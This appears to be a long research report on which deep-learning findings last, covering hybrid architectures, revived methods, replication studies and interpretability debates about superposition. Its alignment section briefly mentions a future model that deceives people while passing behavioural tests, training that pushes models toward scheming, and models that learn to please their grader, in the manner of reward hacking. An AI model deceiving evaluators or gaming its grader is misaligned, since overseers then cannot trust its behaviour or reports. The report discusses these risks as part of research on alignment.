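Ai2 trained Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 6 trillion tokens. It closely follows Ai2's transformer Olmo 3 7B, in which three of every four layers restrict attention to a window of recent tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces those three layers with Gated DeltaNet layers and keeps full attention in the fourth. It reached the same accuracy as Olmo 3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. On ordinary web text, it reached the same loss with 35% fewer.

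The table gives scores on RULER, which tests whether a model can find and use information in long texts. YaRN and DroPE are methods for adapting a trained model to longer texts.

| Model and method | 4k tokens | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

The headline gain at 64,000 tokens is 14.1 points, but it falls to 6 when both models use the same method. The training data also differed. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that the hybrid used an improved data mix from the larger Olmo 3 32B, which may account for part of the 49%.

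Merrill and colleagues controlled for this in a smaller study by training each architecture on identical data, at seven sizes up to 1 billion parameters. They fitted Hoffmann's formula, L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ, to the results. When all five constants could vary, the uncertainty was too large to tell the architectures apart. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid (95% interval 80.2 to 87.1) and 94.9 for the transformer (88.7 to 102.0). If the exponents are the same for both architectures, the transformer needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8 times as much text to make the data term, B/Dᵝ, equally small. At 10²² training operations, the projected loss was 0.042 lower for the hybrid, but the interval ran from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. The hybrid is probably more efficient, but by an uncertain amount.

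It is also unclear how the recurrent layers help. Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) reports that the hybrid's loss was about 0.04 lower than Olmo 3's on nouns, verbs and other content words. The lead nearly disappeared when the next token completed a phrase that had already appeared word for word, which attention can look up. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), Qiao, Xu and colleagues limited the recurrent layers of small hybrids to roughly the last 2,000 tokens, and performance on long documents hardly changed. The same limit on the attention layers made it much worse. So attention seems to supply most of the long-range memory, at least in models of about 100 million parameters. The recurrent layers could still improve retrieval, since *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that they help build the queries that attention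 uses.

### After pretraining

The hybrid kept its lead on only some tests after the next stage of training, in which Ai2 applied much of Olmo 3's recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant. The finished hybrid scored 73.6 on MMLU, compared with Olmo 3's 69.1, but only 10.1 on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with Olmo 3's 23.5. Nathan Lambert, who led this work, guesses in Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* that a hybrid learns differently when trained on examples written by other models and may need different examples.

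The hybrid also had software problems. Rounding errors apparently accumulated in the recurrent state, and scores dropped sharply unless the team turned off a compiler optimization. Turning it off cut the hybrid's speed at 32,000 tokens from 1,499 to 654 tokens per second on each GPU, compared with 1,247 for Olmo 3. Storing the state at higher precision also restored the scores, and later software changes recovered much of the speed. Lambert blames similar problems for the failure of an earlier revival in December 2023, led by the models Mamba and StripedHyena, although those models also did less well when scaled up.

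### What the newest open models use

Hybrids of recurrent and attention layers are now common but not dominant. *SpectralShift* (2026) lists MiniMax-01, Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 among the models with linear recurrent layers. Others include Qwen3-Next from 2025 and Solar Open 2 from July 2026. The ratio of recurrent to attention layers varies. Raschka counts three to one in Qwen3.5 and seven to one in Ling 2.5.

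Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* has 11 entries dated November 2 to 23, 2026. Three have recurrent layers, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. Most of the others save computation by restricting attention to recent tokens or to about 2,000 selected ones. K3.1 Pro combines the two approaches, keeping K3's 69 recurrent layers and making its 24 attention layers selective. But some developers have gone back to using attention in every layer. MiniMax's October 2026 model does so in all 60 layers, and IBM followed its hybrid Granite 4.0 with a 30-billion-parameter Granite 4.1 that uses only attention. The leading closed developers do not publish their architectures.

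Much of the old theory returned with recurrence. Eigenvalues still determine how long a linear layer retains information, and the forget gate remains as α. These layers omit the LSTM's state-dependent gates because those gates prevented parallel training. Parallel training made large recurrent models practical, and developers had a reason to build them because attention needs more and more compute as texts get longer. The new models still have limited memory, as the old ones did, so most of them keep some attention.

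### Neural networks, twice

Neural networks have fallen out of favor and returned twice. The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, has one layer of adjustable weights. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such a network cannot compute certain functions. A simple example is the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A perceptron with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t. To output 1 when only one input is 1, it needs w₁ > t and w₂ > t. To output 0 when both inputs are 0, it needs t ≥ 0, and to output 0 when both are 1, it needs w₁ + w₂ ≤ t. These four conditions cannot all hold, because the first three give w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t.

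The proof is still valid, but it covers only one layer. Minsky and Papert also suspected, wrongly, that extra layers would not help. A network with a hidden layer can detect "at least one" and "both" separately and subtract the second from the first. Researchers lacked a widely known way to train hidden layers until 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, which computes the gradient layer by layer.

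Interest in neural networks faded again from the mid-1990s, when support vector machines and other kernel methods worked well on the small datasets of the time. The older ideas returned almost unchanged in 2012, when AlexNet combined backpropagation with convolutions, much as Yann LeCun's digit-reading networks had in 1989. GPUs and ImageNet's labeled photographs made AlexNet's success possible.

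### Mixture-of-experts

In 1991 Robert Jacobs and colleagues trained several small networks, the experts, together with a gating network that weights their outputs:

y = Σ gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x)

In early mixtures of experts, each expert was meant to specialize in part of a task, but every expert processed every training example, so adding experts increased the computation. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google set all but a few of the weights gᵢ to zero and skipped the corresponding experts. This let them build networks with up to 137 billion parameters while using only a small part for each token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 routed experts per token, so 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active. Ten of the eleven November models in the gallery are mixtures of experts.

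The mixture-of-experts formula came back, but its main purpose changed from specialization to adding parameters with little extra compute. Air Street Press, an investor's newsletter, says it is still unclear how much the experts in current models specialize.

### From Shampoo to Muon

Researchers never declared matrix-based optimizers obsolete, but for years few large projects used them. Adam scales the step for each weight separately, whereas Shampoo, which Vineet Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2018, treats the gradient of a whole layer as a matrix G. It keeps running sums of GGᵀ and GᵀG, here called P and Q, and takes the step

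P^(−¼) G Q^(−¼)

Computing these roots is slow for large layers. The current gradient G can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains their strengths. If P and Q contain only this gradient, then P^(−¼) is UΣ^(−½)Uᵀ and Q^(−¼) is VΣ^(−½)Vᵀ, so the whole step reduces to UVᵀ, in which directions with strengths 10 and 0.1 count equally.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, brought back Shampoo's central calculation in a form that needs less computation. It approximates UVᵀ for a running average of gradients, without Shampoo's running sums P and Q, and needs only a few matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly. According to SourceForge's software directory page *MAI 1 preview*, Kimi K2 was trained with Muon on over 15.5 trillion tokens, with an added limit on attention scores to keep training stable.

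### Ideas that have not returned

Successful revivals are easier to remember than ideas that stayed out of use, such as capsule networks. Hinton and colleagues at Google proposed these networks in 2017, replacing single neurons with groups of neurons that also represent an object's position and size. Dynamic routing sent each group's output to suitable groups in the next layer, which was supposed to help the network recognize objects from new viewpoints.

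Air Street Press attributes the failure of capsule networks to the extra computation that routing required, their sensitivity to settings, and the lack of pretrained versions. They also had no accuracy advantage large enough to justify the effort, since more data and augmentation had reduced the weaknesses of convolutional networks. Attention and mixtures of experts loosely resemble capsule routing because they also select which information or subnetworks to use, but the specific findings about capsules did not return with them.

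Layer-by-layer pretraining is a less clear case. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh trained a deep network one layer at a time without labels. Each layer was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network that learns the statistics of its input. They then fine-tuned the whole stack, and the results helped convince researchers that deep networks could be trained. Within a few years, better starting weights, simpler activation functions and larger labeled datasets made this procedure unnecessary. BERT and GPT later brought back pretraining on unlabeled data, but without Boltzmann machines and with all layers trained together to predict text.

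## What did the findings that lasted have in common?

Capsule networks never came into wide use, while gradient clipping moved from recurrent networks to transformers, and developers still rely on it. Several properties might account for such differences. A finding may be more likely to last if:

- researchers had tested it in a matched comparison;
- it held across several architectures or a wide range of scales;
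- it depended on the data or the task, not on one component of a system;
- it did not depend on a shortage of something that later became plentiful, such as data or compute;
- its discoverers stated the conditions under which it holds;
- it was an observation, not an explanation.

The table applies these properties to 16 findings from the earlier cases. The coding is this report's own judgment, made in hindsight on a small, non-random sample. It covers only the evidence available before the shift or experiment that decided whether each finding lasted, because otherwise every refuted finding would count as well tested, since refuting it took a good test. A comparison of one network with and without a method counts as matched, which is generous. A direct experiment on an explanation also counts as matched. A dash means there was no rival method to compare.

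| Finding | Kind | Matched test | Broad | Data or task | No shortage | Conditions | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss falls as a power law with scale | regularity | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | absorbed |
| Long products make gradients vanish or explode | explanation | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | absorbed |
| Clip large gradients | recipe | yes | no | no | yes | no | absorbed |
| Penalize the slope of a GAN's discriminator | recipe | yes | no | no | yes | yes | absorbed |
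| Features from a large dataset help on other tasks | regularity | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | absorbed |
| Normalize a network's activations | recipe | yes | yes | no | yes | no | absorbed |
| Start the LSTM's forget gate with a bias of 1 | recipe | yes | no | no | yes | yes | retired |
| Features stay fixed in the kernel limit | prediction | – | yes | no | yes | yes | narrowed |
| Use dropout to limit overfitting | recipe | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | narrowed |
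| Differences between word vectors capture relationships | regularity | no | yes | yes | yes | no | narrowed |
| Policy gradient methods need a critic | recipe | no | yes | yes | no | no | narrowed |
| Spend most extra compute on model size | recipe | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | refuted |
| New recurrent cells beat the LSTM | regularity | no | no | no | yes | no | refuted |
| Image recognition needs convolutions | regularity | no | no | no | no | no | refuted |
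| Accurate object detectors need ImageNet pretraining | regularity | no | no | yes | no | no | refuted |
| Batch normalization works by reducing internal covariate shift | explanation | no | no | no | yes | no | refuted |

The clearest pattern involves matched tests. None of the seven findings that had passed a matched test was later refuted, whereas five of the seven that lacked one were. This is partly true by definition, because a finding that passes a fair test is unlikely to prove false in the same setting. But a finding could pass and still lose relevance. Most language models now use neither the forget-gate advice nor dropout, although both were well tested.

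None of the four findings that depended on a shortage of some resource lasted in full. But this column relies most on hindsight, since nobody knew in 2014 which resources would become plentiful. Stating conditions also helped a little. One of the seven findings with stated conditions was refuted, compared with four of the nine without. The one refuted was Kaplan's advice on model size, which came with an explicit formula.

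The other properties were less closely associated with lasting. Four of the nine broadly tested findings were absorbed, compared with two of the seven others, a small difference for so few findings. Findings about data or tasks lasted slightly less often than findings tied to a component. Clipping depends on gradient descent, which developers never replaced, while the forget-gate advice depends on a gate that transformers lack. Whether these findings lasted depended on whether the component stayed in use, which no one could have predicted from the finding itself.

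Observations did not clearly outlast explanations either. But when a finding came with an explanation, the explanation usually failed first. Batch normalization and weight decay kept working after their explanations failed, and the measurements of texture bias still hold even though convolution did not cause the bias. The main exception is the explanation of vanishing and exploding gradients, which still guided the design of recurrent layers in 2023.

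Claims that something is *necessary* fared especially badly. None of the three in the table, about convolutions, ImageNet pretraining and critics, survived intact. The beliefs that transformers need normalization and that recurrence must be nonlinear failed in the same way. Even many successes with a method are weak evidence that nothing else would work. Better evidence requires a serious attempt to do without the method, and in these cases researchers made that attempt late.

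### Which changes to the transformer lasted?

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) provides a better test than a table made in hindsight, which cannot test a prediction, because enough time has passed to compare the paper's results with what developers later adopted. The researchers reimplemented dozens of published changes to the transformer in one codebase and kept the training settings fixed. Most variants had about as many parameters, or used about as much computation, as a standard model with 223 million parameters. The researchers pretrained each variant on web text, fine-tuned it on language understanding, summarization and question answering, and separately trained it on translation.

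Most of the changes did not help. The table shows a few of the results. SuperGLUE is a set of language understanding tasks, scored out of 100.

| Variant | Pretraining loss | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 1.838 | 71.66 |
| SwiGLU activation | 1.789 | 76.00 |
| RMSNorm | 1.821 | 75.45 |
| Switch Transformer (mixture of experts) | 1.758 | 75.38 |
| Evolved Transformer | 1.863 | 73.67 |
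| Universal Transformer | 2.053 | 70.13 |
| Dynamic convolution | 2.047 | 58.30 |

Most of the changes that helped were small, added parameters or computation, or originated in the same codebase. SwiGLU, for example, only replaces a layer's simple nonlinear function with the product of two linear transformations, one of which is passed through a smooth nonlinear function.

Narang and colleagues considered several reasons why the rest had failed. They wrote to the creators of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was correct, so faulty reimplementation seemed unlikely. Poor tuning could explain part of the result. Trying 25 more configurations of the Universal Transformer lowered its loss early in training from 2.40 to 2.265, but the standard model had reached 2.182. They concluded that many improvements probably depend on details of the original implementation or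 task.

Some of the changes that did well in a shared test in 2021 have lasted. RMSNorm, SwiGLU and mixtures of experts are now common in large language models. The later success of mixtures of experts also makes it less likely that they helped in the test only because the codebase suited them. Mixture of softmaxes lowered the loss too, but it made training almost 40% slower and did not become standard.

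Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 newer changes against a baseline that already included RMSNorm and SwiGLU. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. The scores of three baseline runs had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. They used a stricter significance threshold than the usual 5%, because 19 tests at 5% would have a 62% chance of producing at least one false positive if no change had any effect. Two changes passed, HybridNorm and Softpick. HybridNorm then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. Softpick, which sets below-average attention weights to zero, still helped at that size but fell from first place to sixth.

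The title may overstate the failure. The team took seven changes that had scored at least slightly above the baseline at the smaller size and retrained with them at 3 billion parameters. All seven beat the baseline again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Even the smallest gain is more than four times the spread between baseline runs at the smaller size. The team ran the larger baseline only once, so it may have scored unusually low. If its score was typical, several changes that missed the strict threshold do transfer.

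In 2020, *Deep Learning ideas that have stood the test of time* listed techniques that researchers had used repeatedly, including attention, the Adam optimizer, residual networks, transformers, pretraining, GANs and dropout. The list amounts to an informal forecast. The first five techniques are still central. GANs and dropout now have narrower uses, although the list described dropout as crucial for all kinds of deep learning models.

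### When researchers repeated the comparisons

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) distinguishes reproducing a result from reproducing the wider conclusion researchers drew from it. Rankings of methods often fail to reproduce in the second sense because they change with the experimental settings.

Metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together for uses such as image search, is a clear case. By 2019 many papers had reported that their new loss function more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) compared 13 losses using the same network and tuning procedure, and averaged ten runs of each. On a dataset of bird photographs, the nearest image showed the right species 68.1% of the time with the contrastive loss, and no newer loss did better on this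 measure. On cars, the best newer loss scored 85.5%, compared with 81.8% for the contrastive loss.

Much of the apparent progress had come from better networks and from tuning on the test data. Many papers had also copied low baseline scores from an earlier study instead of running the old losses again. Musgrave and colleagues point out that if a gain does not exist, the theory offered to explain it must be wrong.

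Research on pruning produced a lasting finding that removing the smallest weights from a trained network can shrink it considerably with little loss of accuracy, but its rankings of pruning methods did not last. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 papers, many of which confirmed the basic finding. But a quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter with only one. The papers used 195 combinations of dataset and architecture, so the reviewers could not work out which method was best. They did find that switching to a better architecture usually helped more than pruning. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2023) still found unfair comparisons and badly chosen training settings.

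Even a careful comparison may not settle a question. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) examined claims that new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard version of Adam. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe doubled its speed for a small model, so much of the claimed advantage came from a weak baseline. After tuning each of 11 optimizers separately, they found none more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The advantage of the best ones, including Muon, shrank as models grew, and at 1.2 billion parameters they were only about 1.1 times as fast.

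Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, disagreed that the speed advantage over AdamW shrinks at larger scales. They used µP, a recipe from research on infinitely wide networks, to adjust the learning rate as models grew, and made weight decay proportional to 1/width. Muon and two related optimizers then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With incorrect hyperparameter scaling, the advantage quickly vanished.

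Small errors matter a great deal in such estimates. If loss falls as C^(−0.05), where C is compute, then

ΔC/C ≈ (1/0.05) × ΔL/L

so a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about a 40% difference in compute. The two teams used different setups, which makes it hard to say who is right about larger models. Both found a real but modest advantage at small sizes.

### How fast does the literature age?

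Citations offer a rough measure of how long researchers keep using results. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, analyzed about 300,000 papers from 15 fields. In AI, the average age of cited work fell from over 12 years in 2013 to under 7 in 2022. That average stayed roughly constant in the rest of computer science and rose slightly in other sciences. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) found that citations in language processing research peak soon after publication and then decline with a half-life of about four years.

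These figures don't show that findings fail faster. The number of language processing papers in Nguyen and Eger's data grew about 32-fold, and a growing field has more new work to cite even if its old results remain sound. A finding can also lose citations because researchers take it for granted.

Language models are going out of use faster. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) tracked how scientists used 62 of them as research tools. She defined a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half its peak, and found that lifespans were 23% shorter with each later release year. At that rate, a model's lifespan is less than half that of one released three years earlier. She could not include models whose use was still rising, which biases the sample of recent models toward short lifespans, but the result held when she required a minimum age.

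A claim about one model's abilities can become outdated even if the experiment behind it remains valid. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 recent studies and found that the newest model in each was typically 281 days old when the study was published. Only three studies had clearly repeated any tests on a successor. Iacono expects that rankings and claims about what AI cannot do will become outdated fastest, and that findings about people's trust or working habits will last longer. Nobody has yet tested this prediction, and the 40 studies were not a random sample.

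### True but rarely seen in practice

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) discusses three findings that attracted great interest but never described common practice.

In **double descent**, a network's error on new data first falls as the network grows, then rises when the network is large enough to begin memorizing its training examples, and falls again as it grows further. The second fall contradicts the traditional expectation that larger models overfit more. But ordinary regularization and early stopping usually remove the peak in error, and the peak generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models.

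**Grokking** is delayed generalization. A network reaches perfect accuracy on its training examples while still failing on new ones, then suddenly succeeds on the new ones much later. Researchers have seen it mainly on small artificial tasks such as arithmetic, and it weakens as the dataset grows.

According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large, randomly initialized network contains a much smaller one that could reach the same accuracy if trained alone. There is good evidence that such subnetworks exist, but the original method for finding one began with training the large network. It then removed the smallest weights and returned the rest to their starting values. This method saves no training, and attempts to find the subnetworks before training have had limited success.

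Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that phenomena such as double descent and grokking are useful mainly for improving broader theories. Double descent, for instance, led researchers to question whether the number of parameters is a good measure of a model's complexity. The two also warn against explanations that fit only one phenomenon. As a deliberately absurd illustration, they counted how many of a network's parameters became prime numbers after rounding, and found that the count tracked test performance in examples of both double descent and grokking.

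These phenomena are rare partly because the paper deliberately discusses cases with little practical role. It is also hard to prove that they caused later advances. The paper credits lottery tickets with influencing methods that compress models or fine-tune only a few weights, but those methods might have appeared anyway. Still, the three cases show that a finding can remain true and widely cited without affecting how developers train their largest models.

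### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

Two well-known essays offer rival accounts of which ideas survive. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is not the best one.

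Sutton's account fits the four findings in the table that depended on a shortage. Convolutions, ImageNet pretraining for detectors, dropout and critics all became less necessary as data or computation grew. It also fits the survival of scaling laws and pretraining. It does less to explain why normalization and the slope penalty for GANs lasted, since both are hand-designed details. If they count as support because they let networks grow, then almost any useful technique would count too. Convolutions are also an awkward case, because they matched vision transformers when both had billions of training images, so more data removed the need for convolutions without making them a worse choice.

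Hooker's account better explains why recurrence declined and then returned in a form that suits GPUs. It also helps explain why capsule networks failed and why Muon succeeded where Shampoo had not. Pruning fits this account too. Blalock and colleagues note that removing scattered weights makes a network smaller but not necessarily faster, because standard hardware and software are designed for dense blocks of numbers.

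But hardware cannot fully explain which findings lasted. Convolutions also run well on GPUs, and they still lost their dominance in image recognition. Diffusion models overtook GANs even though they generated images much more slowly.

The two accounts are compatible, since one concerns how much computation is available and the other which operations run efficiently. Both mainly explain which methods developers adopt. Neither explains why researchers believed that new recurrent cells beat the LSTM or that batch normalization worked by reducing internal covariate shift. Those beliefs lasted until someone ran the right experiments, which were feasible on the hardware of the time.

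## How long are today's alignment-relevant findings likely to last?

When LSTMs went out of use, advice on training them was no longer needed, and this did little harm. A shift could do more harm to alignment research, because its methods may have to work on systems that do not exist yet. Alignment researchers have to decide how much to assume about those systems.

### How much to assume about future AI

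*Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn*, a forum essay, argues that the more researchers assume about a future system, the easier it is to prove or measure something about it, but the more likely it is that an assumption is false. (The "sharp left turn" is the worry that alignment methods found by trial and error will suddenly stop working once AI becomes much more capable.) Researchers assume a great deal if they expect future systems to be like the LLMs of 2023, and very little if they expect only that future systems will be agents of some kind. The essay argues that research starting from the weaker assumption has framed the alignment problem without getting far in solving it. It recommends assuming only that future systems will be neural networks, and looking for general principles of how they learn.

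Marius Hobbhahn, who now heads the AI safety organization Apollo Research, made a similar case for a "science of deep learning" in 2022. His approach assumes a neural network trained by some form of gradient descent, whereas interpretability research on transformers also assumes a particular architecture. He expected deep learning to last at least another decade. He argued that the approach could predict what testing might miss. A model a hundred times larger than today's might deceive people and still pass every behavioral test, so researchers would need a reason to expect deception before training it. He also gave reasons for doubt, including that progress might be too slow and that the core of the alignment problem might have little to do with neural networks.

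*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also aims to forecast when training will push a model toward scheming, so that developers can intervene early. This is still far off, since the agenda's list of unexplained basics includes why batch normalization works. Simon and colleagues add that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. They want a theory of deep learning to come with stated limits on where it applies, as theories in physics do. For a safety method, that would mean knowing in advance which changes to a system would make the method fail.

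The examples in the forum essay show how much such work can vary in importance. The lottery ticket hypothesis has had little effect on how developers train large models. The quantization model of scaling would matter more if researchers confirmed it. Under this model, a network learns many small skills in order of usefulness, so a simple skill that made it much more capable in general would appear early in training, and a sudden jump in capability late in training would be unlikely.

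Skeptics expect future AI systems to be of a different kind. According to a reply to the essay, human values would have to survive two transitions, first when neural networks overtake people and again when those networks build their successors. The successors might be hand-coded search programs or might learn by the brain's rules, and a science of deep learning would not cover them. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes also expects the most dangerous systems to be brain-like, learning mainly from their own experience rather than from human text. If so, findings about language models might not apply, although findings about rewards still could.

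According to 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese news report on a podcast discussion, Charlie O'Neill of the model-training company Baseten asked how close transformers trained with reinforcement learning come to the best learner that today's chips could run. Further progress may need new basic techniques that current AI cannot invent. In that case, AI might stop improving until someone invented those techniques, and today's findings would hold for longer.

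A small group founded in 2010 to make scaled-up versions of that year's best AI designs safe would have studied support vector machines and hand-designed image features. By 2015, most of its technical results would have described systems that few people still built. The group might have lost its reputation or been too committed to the old designs to switch. But early concrete results could also have attracted people and money, which it could have moved to deep learning. It might also have built datasets and tests, which can outlast methods, as ImageNet did. A group that assumed less about future AI designs in 2010 would have avoided obsolescence but might have had few results to show. A group starting today has one advantage over both, because gradient descent on neural networks has lasted through every shift since 2012.

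### What current findings depend on

Some findings about today's models depend on a part of the transformer, others on how developers train the models, and others on incentives that would exist in almost any system trained for reward. The table matches several of these findings with past cases, though the matches are rough judgments.

| Current finding | Depends on | Similar past case |
|---|---|---|
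| Particular attention heads look up earlier text | a part of the transformer | the LSTM's forget-gate bias |
| Sparse autoencoders untangle a network's concepts | neurons that mix concepts | tricks for stabilizing GANs |
| Concepts correspond to directions | statistics of the training text | word analogies |
| Written reasoning shows what a model is doing | training recipe; limited unwritten reasoning | dropout |
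| Feedback training improves behavior | training recipe; similarity of new situations to training | random crops against small image shifts |
| Models learn to please their grader | incentives | the boat that collected points without racing |

Training on shifted crops helped only with images like those in the training set. Feedback training may have a similar limit if a model learns how to behave only in the situations its developers grade.

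### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Much interpretability research since 2020 has relied on superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping directions. Researchers proposed it to explain neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things, such as one in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions, but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones. The cosine between two random directions in that space is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so they hardly interfere.

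If this is right, a single neuron contributes to many concepts and makes little sense alone. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a list of activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

There are usually many more directions d than entries in x, but only a few of the strengths f are nonzero for any one token. Ideally, each d then stands for one concept.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that he and others misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata had helped discover the circuit that introduced the idea. The circuit seemed to store the concept of a car among neurons for dogs, but he now says that no later neuron reads that combination back out. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the cat-and-car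 neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

He also retrained InceptionV1, the image network behind much of this evidence, with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to at least 99%. Counting positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Another 7% or so have two related functions. He calls the 90% a rough figure because it depends on how many weak activations one counts. A 2023 project that he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, but the tools and criteria have changed since.

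In his account, many neurons that look mixed developed in small steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Other groups reported related evidence both before and after Cammarata's essay. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that a model's computations can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and updates. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1%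 of sampled cases, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

One neuron in their study was active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. The neuron mixes unrelated topics if judged by its inputs, but its effect on the output is simply to add the name "John". So part of the disagreement with earlier work is about what counts as a neuron's meaning.

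*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Their objections can be right even if most neurons are easy to label, because labeling the parts does not explain how they work together.

Model size makes that harder. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, report that a model needs few neurons for any one token. In a mixture-of-experts model, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts raised the loss by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell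 from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. A full account of one prediction therefore has to cover far more neurons in a large model, even if the meaning of each neuron is clear.

The two sides may also be partly right about different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression in the residual stream, which needs it more, but not in the MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise.

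Superposition now looks somewhat like internal covariate shift, an explanation that many people repeated before anyone had tested it well. But most of the evidence against superposition is only weeks old, and no experiment has settled the matter as directly as adding the shift back did for internal covariate shift. If Cammarata is right, sparse autoencoders would be closer to retired than refuted, because they would still work but often be unnecessary. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, but neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

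The new finding may also depend on architecture. In Cammarata's experiments, changes designed to improve learning also made neurons easier to interpret. A later change could make them harder to interpret. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results hold for those companies' unpublished architectures.

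Researchers are also questioning the idea that concepts are directions. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model toward four different tasks, depending on how strongly he adds it. He also found two vectors that each steer toward one task but, when added together, steer toward an unrelated one. If directions always corresponded to concepts, adding a vector more strongly would give more of the same concept, and adding two vectors would combine their concepts. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they do not show that ordinary concept directions behave this way, and he agrees that steering often works well. The claim that concepts are directions may end up being narrowed, as the claim about word analogies was.

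### What happens to attention circuits in hybrid models?

Hybrid models offer an early test of whether findings about transformers carry over. *Who Asks, Who Answers* studied how two hybrid model families, Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0, look up a word in a short list. The prompt contained eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and the model had to give the value for one key.

Attention still performed the lookup, as it does in transformers, but a block of recurrent layers just before it determined which entry it looked up. When the researchers copied that block's output from a prompt about one key into a prompt about another, Qwen3.5-9B answered about the first key in 97% to 99% of cases. Someone who studied only the attention layers would have located the lookup but missed the recurrent layers that control it.

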